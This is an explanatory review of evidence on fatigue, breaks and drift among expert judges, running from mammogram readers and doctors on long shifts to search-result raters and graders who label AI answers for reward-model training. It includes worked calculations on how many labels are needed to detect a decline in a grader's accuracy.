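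The trial ran for up to a year at each of 46 centres and covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. For each batch, typically of about 35 women, software randomly assigned the two readers to see the cases in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and in 0.87% when they were the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 fewer cancers per 10,000 women to 4 more, which is below the 5 more the team had hoped for. In most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have masked a benefit. But there was also no benefit in the 16 centres where the second reader could not see it.

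This doesn't by itself show that readers stay equally good throughout a batch. Suppose each reader catches 90% of the cancers in the first half of a batch and 70% in the second half. If their mistakes are independent and they read in the same order, they both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half (0.1 × 0.1) and 9% in the second (0.3 × 0.3), or 5% on average. If they read in opposite orders, one reader sees each cancer while fresh and the other while tired, so they both miss 3% (0.1 × 0.3). Even with this steep decline, reversing the order would find only about 2 more cancers per 10,000 women, well within the trial's margin of error.

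The results for individual readers are more informative. A reader's odds of detecting a cancer were about 1% lower at the 40th case than at the first, with an interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. That rules out a decline close to the one in the example. But the recall rate, the share of women whom a reader wanted to call back for more tests, fell from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth.

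### Why performance need not fall within a batch

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had expected a decline like the one Mackworth found among people watching a pointer, and they suggest several reasons why it did not appear. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, whereas the decline in vigilance experiments is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes. The readers were also experienced, and their decisions affected real patients, unlike those made in an experimenter's test.

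The task differs too. Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss one. A tumour stays on the screen while the reader looks, and readers set their own pace and choose when to rest.

Readers often go through several batches without stopping, so the same data also cover longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed readers for up to 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. They also counted cancers found within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed. Over the 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

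Case mix is unlikely to explain the fall in recalls. Recalls fell both for readers who went through a batch forwards and for those who went through it backwards, so readers recalled the same women less often when their cases came late in the batch.

The researchers found no significant loss in cancer detection, and they conclude that accuracy improves with time on task. The evidence is less firm than that conclusion suggests. They estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women, with an interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 200 women, this is a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Readers also decided when to stop. If tired readers took a break while alert ones carried on, the results for late cases would overstate how well readers perform after a long time on task.

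A stricter criterion could explain both the fall in recalls and a small drop in cancers detected. After a night away from work, readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women among their first 30 cases and 3.5% after more than 90 cases. Suppose a reader detects 75% of cancers at the start and her ability to distinguish cancer from healthy tissue (d') stays the same. Assuming normal curves with equal spread, a criterion strict enough to reduce her false alarms that much would also lower her detection rate to about 70%. Among 10,000 women, 90 of them with cancer, she would spare about 120 healthy women further tests and miss about four more cancers, some of which the second reader would catch.

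A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, fits this explanation well. Over the first 100 cases of a session, false alarms fell by 19% and detected cancers fell by 5%. The same calculation predicts that the change in criterion alone would reduce detected cancers by about 4%. The data are observational, though, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

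### Fewer 24-hour shifts, fewer errors

Trainee doctors in American hospitals have often worked more than 24 hours at a stretch, losing a night's sleep on top of the long hours. In *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) tested a shorter schedule for interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

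On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work, and each stayed overnight every third night and worked up to 34 hours continuously. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and each worked at most about 16 hours at a time. The two schedules were randomly assigned to two units, and each intern worked one schedule in each unit. The new schedule gave them nearly an hour more sleep a day.

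Doctors followed the interns day and night and noted possible mistakes. These observers knew which schedule was in force, but two other doctors who did not know classified each incident. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in the unit for one day) on the traditional schedule, which had long shifts, and 100.1 on the new schedule, which had shorter ones. The rate was therefore 36% higher on the traditional schedule, or 26% lower on the new one. A rough calculation from the error counts gives an interval of 5% to 75% for the 36% increase.

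Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days, a large drop, but one based on only about 24 errors and 3 errors. The trial did not show that fewer patients came to harm. Staff caught many of the errors in time, and the trial had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% change in preventable injuries.

### Deaths and complications

In 2011, American regulators limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts. Two national trials then tested whether relaxing the rules would harm patients. Both randomised whole training programmes, so they measured the effect of a policy rather than the effect of tiredness on a particular decision.

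In the FIRST trial, 118 surgical training programmes followed either the existing duty-hour limits or more flexible ones that kept an 80-hour week. Deaths and serious complications did not differ significantly between the two groups, according to a summary by AHRQ, the American agency for healthcare quality (*National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*, 2017).

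The iCOMPARE trial did the same in 63 internal medicine programmes. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in programmes with flexible hours and from 12.7% to 12.2% in those with the standard limits. Flexible hours counted as no worse if the trial could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. They met that test narrowly, with an upper limit of 0.93 points. The result does not rule out 9 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which would be a serious harm.

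These trials are compatible with the one in Boston. Tired trainees can make more errors without changing death rates much, because an intern's mistake seldom kills anyone. Senior doctors and nurses catch many mistakes, and most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room.

Records from before and after rule changes look more favourable to short shifts. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) covers 108 studies, eight of them randomised. The odds of death were 16% lower with the shorter shifts in studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, which were mostly observational. The two randomised trials in the analysis of deaths showed no significant effect (risk ratio 1.02, interval 1.00 to 1.05).

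General progress in medicine probably explains part of the gap, since death rates tend to fall over time regardless of the rules on hours. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies that ran for more than five years, the association in non-surgical specialties disappeared. Shorter shifts may still protect the doctors themselves. In one study in the review, first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes after the 2011 limits.

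### More handovers and more patients

With shorter shifts, doctors hand over their patients more often, and the new doctor may miss that a drug caused a reaction or that a test result is due. Suppose shorter shifts prevent 20 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days but add one handover per patient per day. If each extra handover has a 2% chance of causing a serious error, the extra handovers would cause an average of 20 serious errors over the same period, which cancels the gain.

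The Boston team planned for this by having the outgoing and incoming interns overlap for an hour in the evening, with a senior resident supervising. In one randomised trial that Daitch and colleagues describe, schedules under the 2011 limits increased handovers and lowered the perceived quality of care. The extra handovers are a plausible reason why shorter shifts haven't reduced deaths, but the large trials did not count the errors that handovers caused.

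Staffing may matter more. In Boston, three interns scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week together supplied roughly 240 hours, and four interns scheduled for 60 to 63 hours supplied slightly more, so the shorter shifts did not require anyone to look after more patients.

Sixteen years later, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) reported a larger trial in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. Six American intensive care units for children each spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours. Residents slept nearly four hours more a week on the shorter shifts, but they made serious errors more often, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. After adjustment for the unit and the period, the rate was 53% higher on the shorter shifts.

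The hospitals had not added enough staff, so the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8. The three units that already had the most patients per resident did worse on the shorter shifts. Errors fell by about three-quarters in the unit with the fewest patients per resident. Charles Czeisler, one of the researchers, describes a "breaking point" at which additional patients lead to many more errors (Brigham and Women's Hospital, *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*).

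Workload is the most likely explanation, but the trial does not establish it. The shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46% with one way of adjusting for the number of patients, and to raise them by 32% with another. Six units are too few to settle which adjustment is right. Handovers are a less likely cause, because the old schedule already involved handing over many patients every evening.

### Rest breaks

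A break is cheaper than an extra doctor, but the evidence for breaks is much weaker. In laboratory experiments, breaks usually reduce the decline in vigilance. Fewer studies have tested them at work. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton noted in 2019 that nobody had robustly tested break scheduling in radiology practice.

The mammogram readers took breaks when they liked. After a break they read more slowly again and their recall rates partly reset, to about 4.7% after a pause of at least 20 minutes and about 5% after at least eight hours. Breaks made them more willing to recall women, which led to more false alarms, but there is no clear sign that breaks made them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore advise against compulsory breaks and recommend uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the reader chooses.

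The nurses in Allan and colleagues' Scottish study grew more cautious the longer they went without a break, and arranged for more callers to see someone the same day. Mammogram readers seem to change in the opposite direction, becoming less inclined to call for further care. If both findings are right, perhaps each group increasingly chooses the option that feels easier or safer in its own job, and a break partly reverses this.

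But the helpline study had no reference standard, and nobody assigned the breaks at random. A nurse who can take a break only when the lines are quiet will return to different conditions from those she left. Andersson and colleagues found no clear change around breaks on the Swedish advice line, and release rates in the American bail court were about the same before and after lunch.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of airport X-ray screeners in which one group worked for the usual 20 minutes at a time and another could work for up to an hour, stopping when they chose. The two groups detected similar shares of the fake threats that the software inserted into the images, and the second group felt more engaged. But detection declined over time when bags came through very fast, so a schedule that works at a comfortable pace may fail when screeners are busier.

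### What clinicians do for themselves

Experts also try to manage fatigue themselves. Maier, Lawrie and colleagues (2025), in *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*, interviewed five GPs and five advanced nurse practitioners at a Scottish service for urgent cases on nights and weekends. Most said decisions got harder towards the end of a shift. Some became quicker to prescribe antibiotics, while others began to doubt themselves and worry about rare diseases.

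All ten talked about breaks, and most found them helpful. One nurse objected that a break partly defeats its purpose because the queue grows in the meantime. Several had cut down on nights or long shifts. Others followed the same fixed structure with every patient, asked a colleague to check their thinking or reread guidelines they already knew. One GP said they deliberately tried harder as they became more tired.

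Most also described cherry-picking, or choosing the next patient by how easy the case looks instead of by urgency. One nurse avoided patients with abdominal pain late in a shift because it has many possible causes and she feared missing one. This may well prevent a mistake by a tired nurse, but it leaves the patient waiting or passes the problem to a colleague. It also makes the late cases in the records look easier than the early ones, so researchers who ignored it could miss a real decline in performance.

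Interviews like these can show what people notice, what they try and what gets in their way, but not whether the late decisions were worse or whether rereading a guideline prevented any errors. People cannot report mistakes they never learned of. Two of the ten said their decisions stayed the same all shift, and they may be right or may not have noticed a change. Feelings are a poor guide here, since reported tiredness did not track the changes in people's choices in Wiehler and colleagues' experiment.

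Maier and colleagues suggest that the interviews fit a loss of motivation better than a resource that runs out, since people could still make an effort when they wanted to. But people who save a dwindling resource for important cases might describe their day in much the same way.

### Which remedies have the best support

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence about them, not by how well they work.

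| Remedy | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite reading orders for mammograms | One very large randomised trial | No clear gain in cancers found |
| Shorter shifts without guaranteed extra staff | Three randomised trials in many hospitals | No clear effect on deaths in two, more serious errors in the other |
| Shorter shifts with an extra intern | One randomised trial in one hospital | Fewer serious errors, effect on injuries unknown |
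| Rest breaks | Laboratory experiments and field comparisons | Often less decline in the laboratory, effect on accuracy at work unclear |
| Routines, guidelines and colleagues' advice | Interviews | Clinicians value them, effect on accuracy unknown |

Of these measures, ending 24-hour shifts while keeping the number of patients per doctor steady has the best evidence for reducing errors. It is also the most expensive, and the evidence comes from people who had lost a night's sleep, so it is little help in deciding whether to cut an eight-hour day to six. Randomised trials also support AI aids for colonoscopy.

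Some inexpensive changes still need proper testing. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton propose putting the most safety-critical tasks early in a shift. The Shanghai hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* gave its radiologists at least 24 hours off before a night shift, which may help explain why seniors corrected no more of their reports at night than during the day. The study did not compare this with a shorter rest.

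## Do people who label and grade text drift over long stretches?

A grader usually reads a question and one or more AI answers, then scores each answer against written criteria or chooses the better one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants compared two answers side by side on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers use such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the AI to give answers the reward model scores highly. The work resembles marking essays more than reading scans, because the answers can be long and there is often no reference standard.

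Very little research has followed graders through a working day. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired people labelling data, but it had to assume how much fatigue worsens their work because its literature review found no figures for specific tasks. The best evidence comes from similar work, such as rating search results, labelling social media posts and marking students' answers.

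### Search results at Bing

Microsoft employs judges to rate how well web pages answer search queries. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand of these ratings from around the world. The judges used a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. The judges had studied tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test. They were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

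Scores rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session, which could include breaks of up to an hour. The pages came in random order, so the later ones should not have been better. As a session went on, judges also gave consecutive pages more similar scores and spent less time on each. Thomas and colleagues suggest that tired judges found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it thoroughly.

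Practice also makes people faster, but it doesn't easily explain why the scores converged. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 online workers rated five items in random order. Their scores for the best and worst items were closest together at the start and moved apart later, probably because people avoid extreme scores until they have seen more of the range. If the Bing judges had still been learning to use the scale, their scores should have spread out too.

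Time of day had a different effect from time on task. Judges gave much lower scores between 2 and 6 a.m. than at other times, and at 2 p.m. their scores were almost 2 points above average. Differences between the people working at each hour did not explain this pattern. Judges seem to become more generous during a long session but harsher in the middle of the night, so a single correction for tiredness would not fix both effects.

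These changes are large enough to matter, because two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. But the study had no reference standard, so it cannot show whether early or late scores were more accurate. Scores closer together can still rank the pages correctly.

### Hate speech and sentiment

Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators became less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they worked through a list. The effect was statistically significant but small. The annotators may have got used to offensive language, or started to demand more evidence, as mammogram readers seem to during a long session.

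In another of Beck's experiments, annotators checked labels they believed an AI had produced. They were less likely to correct a label if flagging an error also meant supplying the right value. This result is about the effort of a single answer, not the length of a session, but it shows that a form can make one answer easier than another even for someone who isn't tired.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger change among three students labelling tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a short training round, they labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify, in seven batches over about ten weeks. Any two students gave the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last, based on a conversion of the published agreement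 scores.

The students also gave the same label in longer runs, averaging 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training and between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot" labelling, but runs also get longer when one label is more common. If tweets come in random order, the average run is 1/(1 − Σp²), where each p is the share of tweets with a given label. The whole corpus is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. A batch split 55%, 35% and 10% would give 1.8, even if the students were fully alert.

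The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Pairs of students who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 98% |
| A minute to a day | 506 | 84% |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 72% |

The delay cannot have changed a label by itself. The researchers point out that the later batches coincided with deadlines and tests, when the students spread their work over more days. They may have been tired or distracted by then. Students who labelled the same tweets within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together and talking. They could not see each other's labels on the screen, but conversation could have raised early agreement. The early figures would then be too high, and the students' own judgement might hardly have declined.

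### Marking students' answers

A study of English test scoring provides more direct evidence on accuracy. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 people who scored recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test. Each worked one of four shift patterns, which differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked on a task without a break. Of about 14,000 recordings, 5,446 already had "true" scores, so the researchers could check how often the raters were right.

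Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. This suggests that long stretches can make scores worse, not just more generous or severe.

Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, looked for a similar decline in ordinary university marking. Their main analysis covers 10 million pieces of work at a large American university, using records from Canvas, a system through which students hand in work and staff mark it. The 50th to 60th pieces in a marker's pile for one assignment scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. Comments on them were also more negative and slightly less polite.

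A student's place in the pile seems to affect their mark, whether or not weaker students tend to come later. Canvas lists students by surname. Students early in the alphabet got higher marks than those late in it when markers kept that order, but lower marks when markers worked from Z to A. Marks also fell in piles whose order had little to do with surnames. This is weaker evidence, because markers chose the order and may have left confusing work until last.

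The effect of a student's place in the pile may be much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. In alphabetical piles, students whose surnames began with A were eighth on average, and those with Z were fortieth. If marks fall by 0.2 standard deviations over 50 places, the Z students' marks should be about 0.13 standard deviations lower than the A students'. The paper reports surname effects of about that size in its text, but its graph of the same results shows effects of no more than about 0.02. The American broadcaster KQED reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between surnames from A to E and those from U to Z. If marks have a standard deviation of ten points, that is 0.06 standard deviations.

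Pei and colleagues also found that students whose work came late in the pile more often questioned their marks or asked for a regrade, even after adjustment for the mark. They take this as a sign of poorer marking, but they defined a piece's position by the last time a marker changed its mark. If a student complains about the fifth piece in the pile and the marker revises it, that piece moves to the end. Late work would then show more complaints even if the marking never got worse.

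In a much smaller study, *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students graded between 8 and 12 project presentations, and the share of top grades did not differ significantly by a presentation's place in the order. Grading so few presentations would hardly tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a full day of grading.

### Judging the same thing twice

People who judge the same item twice often contradict themselves for reasons other than drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When their original preference was slight, they repeated it only 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

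Choosing the same answer twice in 68% of pairs could happen without any change over those three days. A grader who has a settled favourite in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time will repeat her choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, however alert she is. To find out whether she gets worse during a shift, researchers would have to measure how often she picks her favourite early and late in the shift. They would need about 1,100 comparisons from each part to have the standard 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%.

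Other studies find that people are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave the same AI answer a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 people labelled short texts twice, two weeks apart, and chose the same label 74.2% of the time. Two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

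Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided each of three Sumerian myths into episodes on three occasions, five weeks to ten months apart, and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "return". Shvets measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the episodes began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes.

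The readings took place months apart, so the study doesn't measure the effects of fatigue. It suggests that experts rereading an AI answer could mark the same points where the argument changes direction, but label the same step differently than before.

### Tiredness, boredom, learning or new instructions?

Practice may improve a grader's work. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people, including psychologists and communication experts, to label attempts at social influence in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts in the first week and about 175 more over the next two, then repeated the original 30. The average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Experts also listed more possible consequences per text the second time (3.27, up from 2.28), but non-experts did not.

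This looks more like learning than tiredness, though having seen the texts before could also have made people faster. After the first 30 texts, the researchers held a session to answer questions, so clearer instructions may have contributed. The schedule was also light. At about six minutes a text, the middle two weeks required under nine hours of work a week.

The explanations are also hard to separate in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), in which one annotator rated some images again after six months. The researchers suggest that the annotator had become more critical, but also that having fewer images the second time may have made careful work easier.

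Researchers could distinguish these explanations better by hiding the same answers at random points in several shifts. Suppose a grader gives answers of equal quality an average of 70 on Monday morning and 74 by Monday evening. If the average returns to 70 on Tuesday morning, tiredness or boredom is a likely cause. If it is still 74, she has probably changed her standard, perhaps through learning. To tell boredom from tiredness, researchers could switch her to a different but equally demanding task, which should help if she is bored but not if she is tired.

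New instructions should change everyone's scores from the same date, however long each person has been working. Other events can also shift many people's scores at once. In April 2021, one of Bing's daily average scores fell by almost 1.5 points, when it usually changed by about 0.1 from day to day. Most of the fall came from judges in a few countries, and Thomas and colleagues suspect a religious festival, since neither the judging system nor the workload had changed. When judges rated the pages again later, the scores returned to normal.

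### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that graders under sustained strain from distressing work may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's choices between answers. The hypothesis is about distress rather than long hours, since someone can be upset in the first hour of a shift or calm in the eighth.

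The paper contains no measurements of graders. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material. It is unclear how often people who compare AI answers work under similar conditions.

The argument uses a simple model. If a fraction f of the choices come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of picking a comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, which gives a rise of 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Nobody knows the real values. Collecting more choices doesn't remove the shift, because it always goes in the same direction, and the trained AI could favour comforting answers more strongly as a result.

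Their most direct prediction is that the longer graders are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional approval. Testing this requires records of individual graders' work, which AI companies generally don't share. Stable preferences within sessions and over time, after accounting for the topic, the version of the AI and the instructions, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

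The paper also describes a planned pilot study that would compare how three versions of one open model respond to distressed and neutral messages. The study could show that some versions are more comforting, but not that strained graders caused the difference, because the developers may have wanted a comforting assistant. A better test would randomly assign graders to distressing or neutral material and then give both groups the same pairs of answers. To test the effect of long hours as well, researchers could randomise whether graders see those pairs early or late in a shift.

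### What is known about graders' working conditions

Outsiders can rarely check existing data for drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that available datasets often record when someone made a choice but usually not how long they had been working, when they took breaks or how heavy their workload was. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timing information needed to test whether choices are stable.

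*Consistency is Key* searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers involved no labelling, so the reporting rate among those that did is higher than 56 in 80,000. Of the 56, 15 did not make clear how long annotators waited before labelling items again, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for expert-graded AI evaluations, so it is not known how often they report session lengths, hours or breaks.

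Some recent papers publish useful details about timing. Markiewicz and colleagues give the schedule and the time per text, and Abdulmumin and colleagues released the time of every label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that online workers spent an average of 35 minutes on about 20 items, much less than a full day of expert grading.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer. Its participants each rated 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers tracked their pace to look for fatigue. The median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds across participants. At those speeds, the whole task would take about two to seven hours.

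The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast participant, a professional reader, partly because that person's pace stayed steady. A steady pace is good evidence that the participant didn't rush at the end, but the ratings could still have become less accurate. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of AI answers, found that rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Extra time can therefore be a sign of either care or indecision.

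## How should long expert grading shifts for AI training be arranged?

There is little research on graders themselves, so an employer planning grading shifts has to borrow findings from other work and check whether they hold. Mammogram readers and Bing's judges both became more inclined to give one kind of answer during a session, and graders could easily do the same. Night work and short deadlines probably harm grading too. Findings that depend on a waiting queue or a status quo option apply less well to grading, because a grader who must choose between two answers can't put off the decision unless the form offers a tie.

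Grading is also easier to organise than medicine or law. Unfinished grading can wait until the morning. The employer can shuffle the order of answers, which rules out case mix and selective dropout as explanations for changes in grading over a shift, and can give the same answer to several people at different times of day. The main difficulty is that only some answers, such as solutions to maths problems, have a reference standard.

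### What a tired label is worth

Suppose a grader who picks the better of two answers is wrong 10% of the time when fresh and 14% late in the shift (both figures are invented), and that her errors favour neither model. If model A's answer really is better in 60% of pairs and model B's in 40%, perfect labels would show a lead of 20 percentage points for A. An error rate of e shrinks that lead by a factor of 1 − 2e, to 16 points when she is fresh and 14.4 when she is tired. The chance variation in the measured lead stays about the same, and it falls with the square root of the number of labels. The information in each label is therefore proportional to (1 − 2e)²:

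Fresh: (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64

Late: (1 − 0.28)² = 0.52

A label made late in a shift provides about 81% as much information as a fresh one. If the same expert could do the extra hour the next morning for the same pay, the employer should wait. But experts are scarce, and the alternative may be to recruit another one. At $100 an hour, late work costs about $123 for as much information as a fresh hour provides. A new expert who needs ten paid hours of training before 40 hours of grading costs $125 per hour of grading. The late hour is therefore slightly cheaper, but only until the error rate for late work rises above about 14%. If training added 50% to the cost instead of 25%, the limit would be about 17%.

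If the tired grader also slows from ten answers an hour to eight, her late hour is worth only 65% of a fresh one.

The 81% figure applies when the employer averages many labels, for example to compare two models. Tiredness does more harm when a few labels settle a single question. If three graders vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when the graders are fresh and 5.3% when tired. Labels used as an answer key should therefore come from fresh graders.

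### Drift that everyone shares

If all the graders' standards drift in the same direction during a shift, the drift can bias a comparison between models, while random errors only make it less precise. Suppose two models are equally good and fresh graders give both an average of 70 out of 100. Late in the shift, all the graders become more generous and give 72. If they always grade model B's answers late, B appears to lead by two points. Hiring more graders doesn't remove this false lead, and it makes the employer more confident in it.

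This can easily happen by accident because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, a company may have its existing system scored before the new one is ready. At Bing, average scores differed by 6.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring hours of the day, more than the usual gap between two versions of the search engine. Scores also varied by about two points with the day of the week.

Training could enlarge a small shift in people's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a rise from 50% to 53% in the chance that people prefer one answer to another. In the usual model, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first, so this shift adds about 0.12 to the difference. Training then multiplies the odds that the AI gives the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from its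 original behaviour. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. The formula describes ideal training, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system.

Graders who work under the same conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent graders. If the correlation between their judgements is ρ, n graders provide as much evidence as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, 200 graders provide as much evidence as about ten independent ones.

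Putting both models' answers in random order removes the false lead in the example, because each model gets the same share of generous scores. It doesn't correct absolute scores, so a figure such as "90% of this model's answers are acceptable" could still be too high. The gap between models can also change if graders only accept or reject answers. A more lenient criterion might raise one model's acceptance rate from 50% to 62% but another's only from 95% to 97%, because the second model's rate has little room to rise. The better model still comes first, but its lead drops from 45 points to 35.

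Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, describe a related problem with accept-or-reject decisions. They measure an item's quality by its log-odds of acceptance. Two groups can have the same average quality on this scale but different acceptance rates if quality varies more in one group. In a simulation of this case, comparing plain acceptance rates produced a false difference in 18% of runs with 30 batches and 55% of runs with 150. Li and Ding recommend fitting a model of the judging process instead. But an employer who only wants to know which AI gives acceptable answers more often may reasonably prefer the plain rates.

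### How many answers it takes to see a decline

A rise in errors from 10% to 14% is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, an employer needs the following number of answers with known right scores from each part of the shift:

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

Here 0.04 is the difference in error rates, the bracket contains the variances, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level.

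Suppose 50 experts each grade ten answers an hour, and the employer compares the first two hours of the shift with the last two. Each day, each expert grades 20 answers in each period, including two with known right scores. Collecting 1,030 answers with known scores per period would take one expert 515 days but all 50 only 11, so the employer should pool their results.

Pooling results across people gives the average decline, but individuals differ. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines online workers who each labelled 200 small images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker was almost always right for about 120 images and then became much worse. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. This second worker passed eight of the ten checks, so passing checks doesn't rule out drift. The researchers chose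 these workers because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are. An employer could notice a collapse like the first worker's. Detecting a rise in one person's errors from 10% to 30% takes about 60 questions with known answers per period, or 30 days at two per period each day. Smaller individual declines would usually go unnoticed.

Drift in average scores is easier to find because it doesn't require knowing the correct scores. If answers are graded in random order, early and late ones are equally good on average, so any difference in their average scores comes from the graders or from chance. With a standard deviation of 25 points, finding a two-point shift takes about 2,450 answers per period, which the 50 experts would grade in three days of ordinary work.

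When answers have no right score, the employer can measure consistency by slipping in pairs of answers that the grader has already compared. A grader who departs from her settled preference 10% of the time will repeat her choice in 82% of pairs, and one who departs from it 14% of the time will repeat it in 76%. Detecting that drop takes about 700 repeated pairs from each part of the shift. Both gradings of a pair must come from the same part, for example two late afternoons several days apart. If each expert regrades one pair in each part of the shift every day, this takes 14 days. Graders who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are.

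Having a grader mark an early answer again late in the shift can also show which way their grading has drifted. Exam organisations have a similar problem, and *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) discusses how to check whether scores from two occasions are comparable. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows that finding a direction can take many repeats. Two annotators labelled passages from research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each, and kept the same label for 61 and 67 of them. The researchers used McNemar's test, which checks whether labels changed mostly in one direction. One annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times. The other changed to it twice and never away from it.

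Neither result was significant, but two changes are too few to reach significance on the exact test, which needs at least six, all in the same direction. The second annotator may have drifted, since they called 5.6% of items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second.

Repeat readings may also reveal graders who secretly use an AI. Shvets suggests that labels that stay unusually stable between readings could be a warning sign, but bases this on one human reader. Runs of identical labels are also easy to check for, and Abdulmumin and colleagues treat runs of five or more as a conservative sign of careless labelling.

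### A schedule and its price

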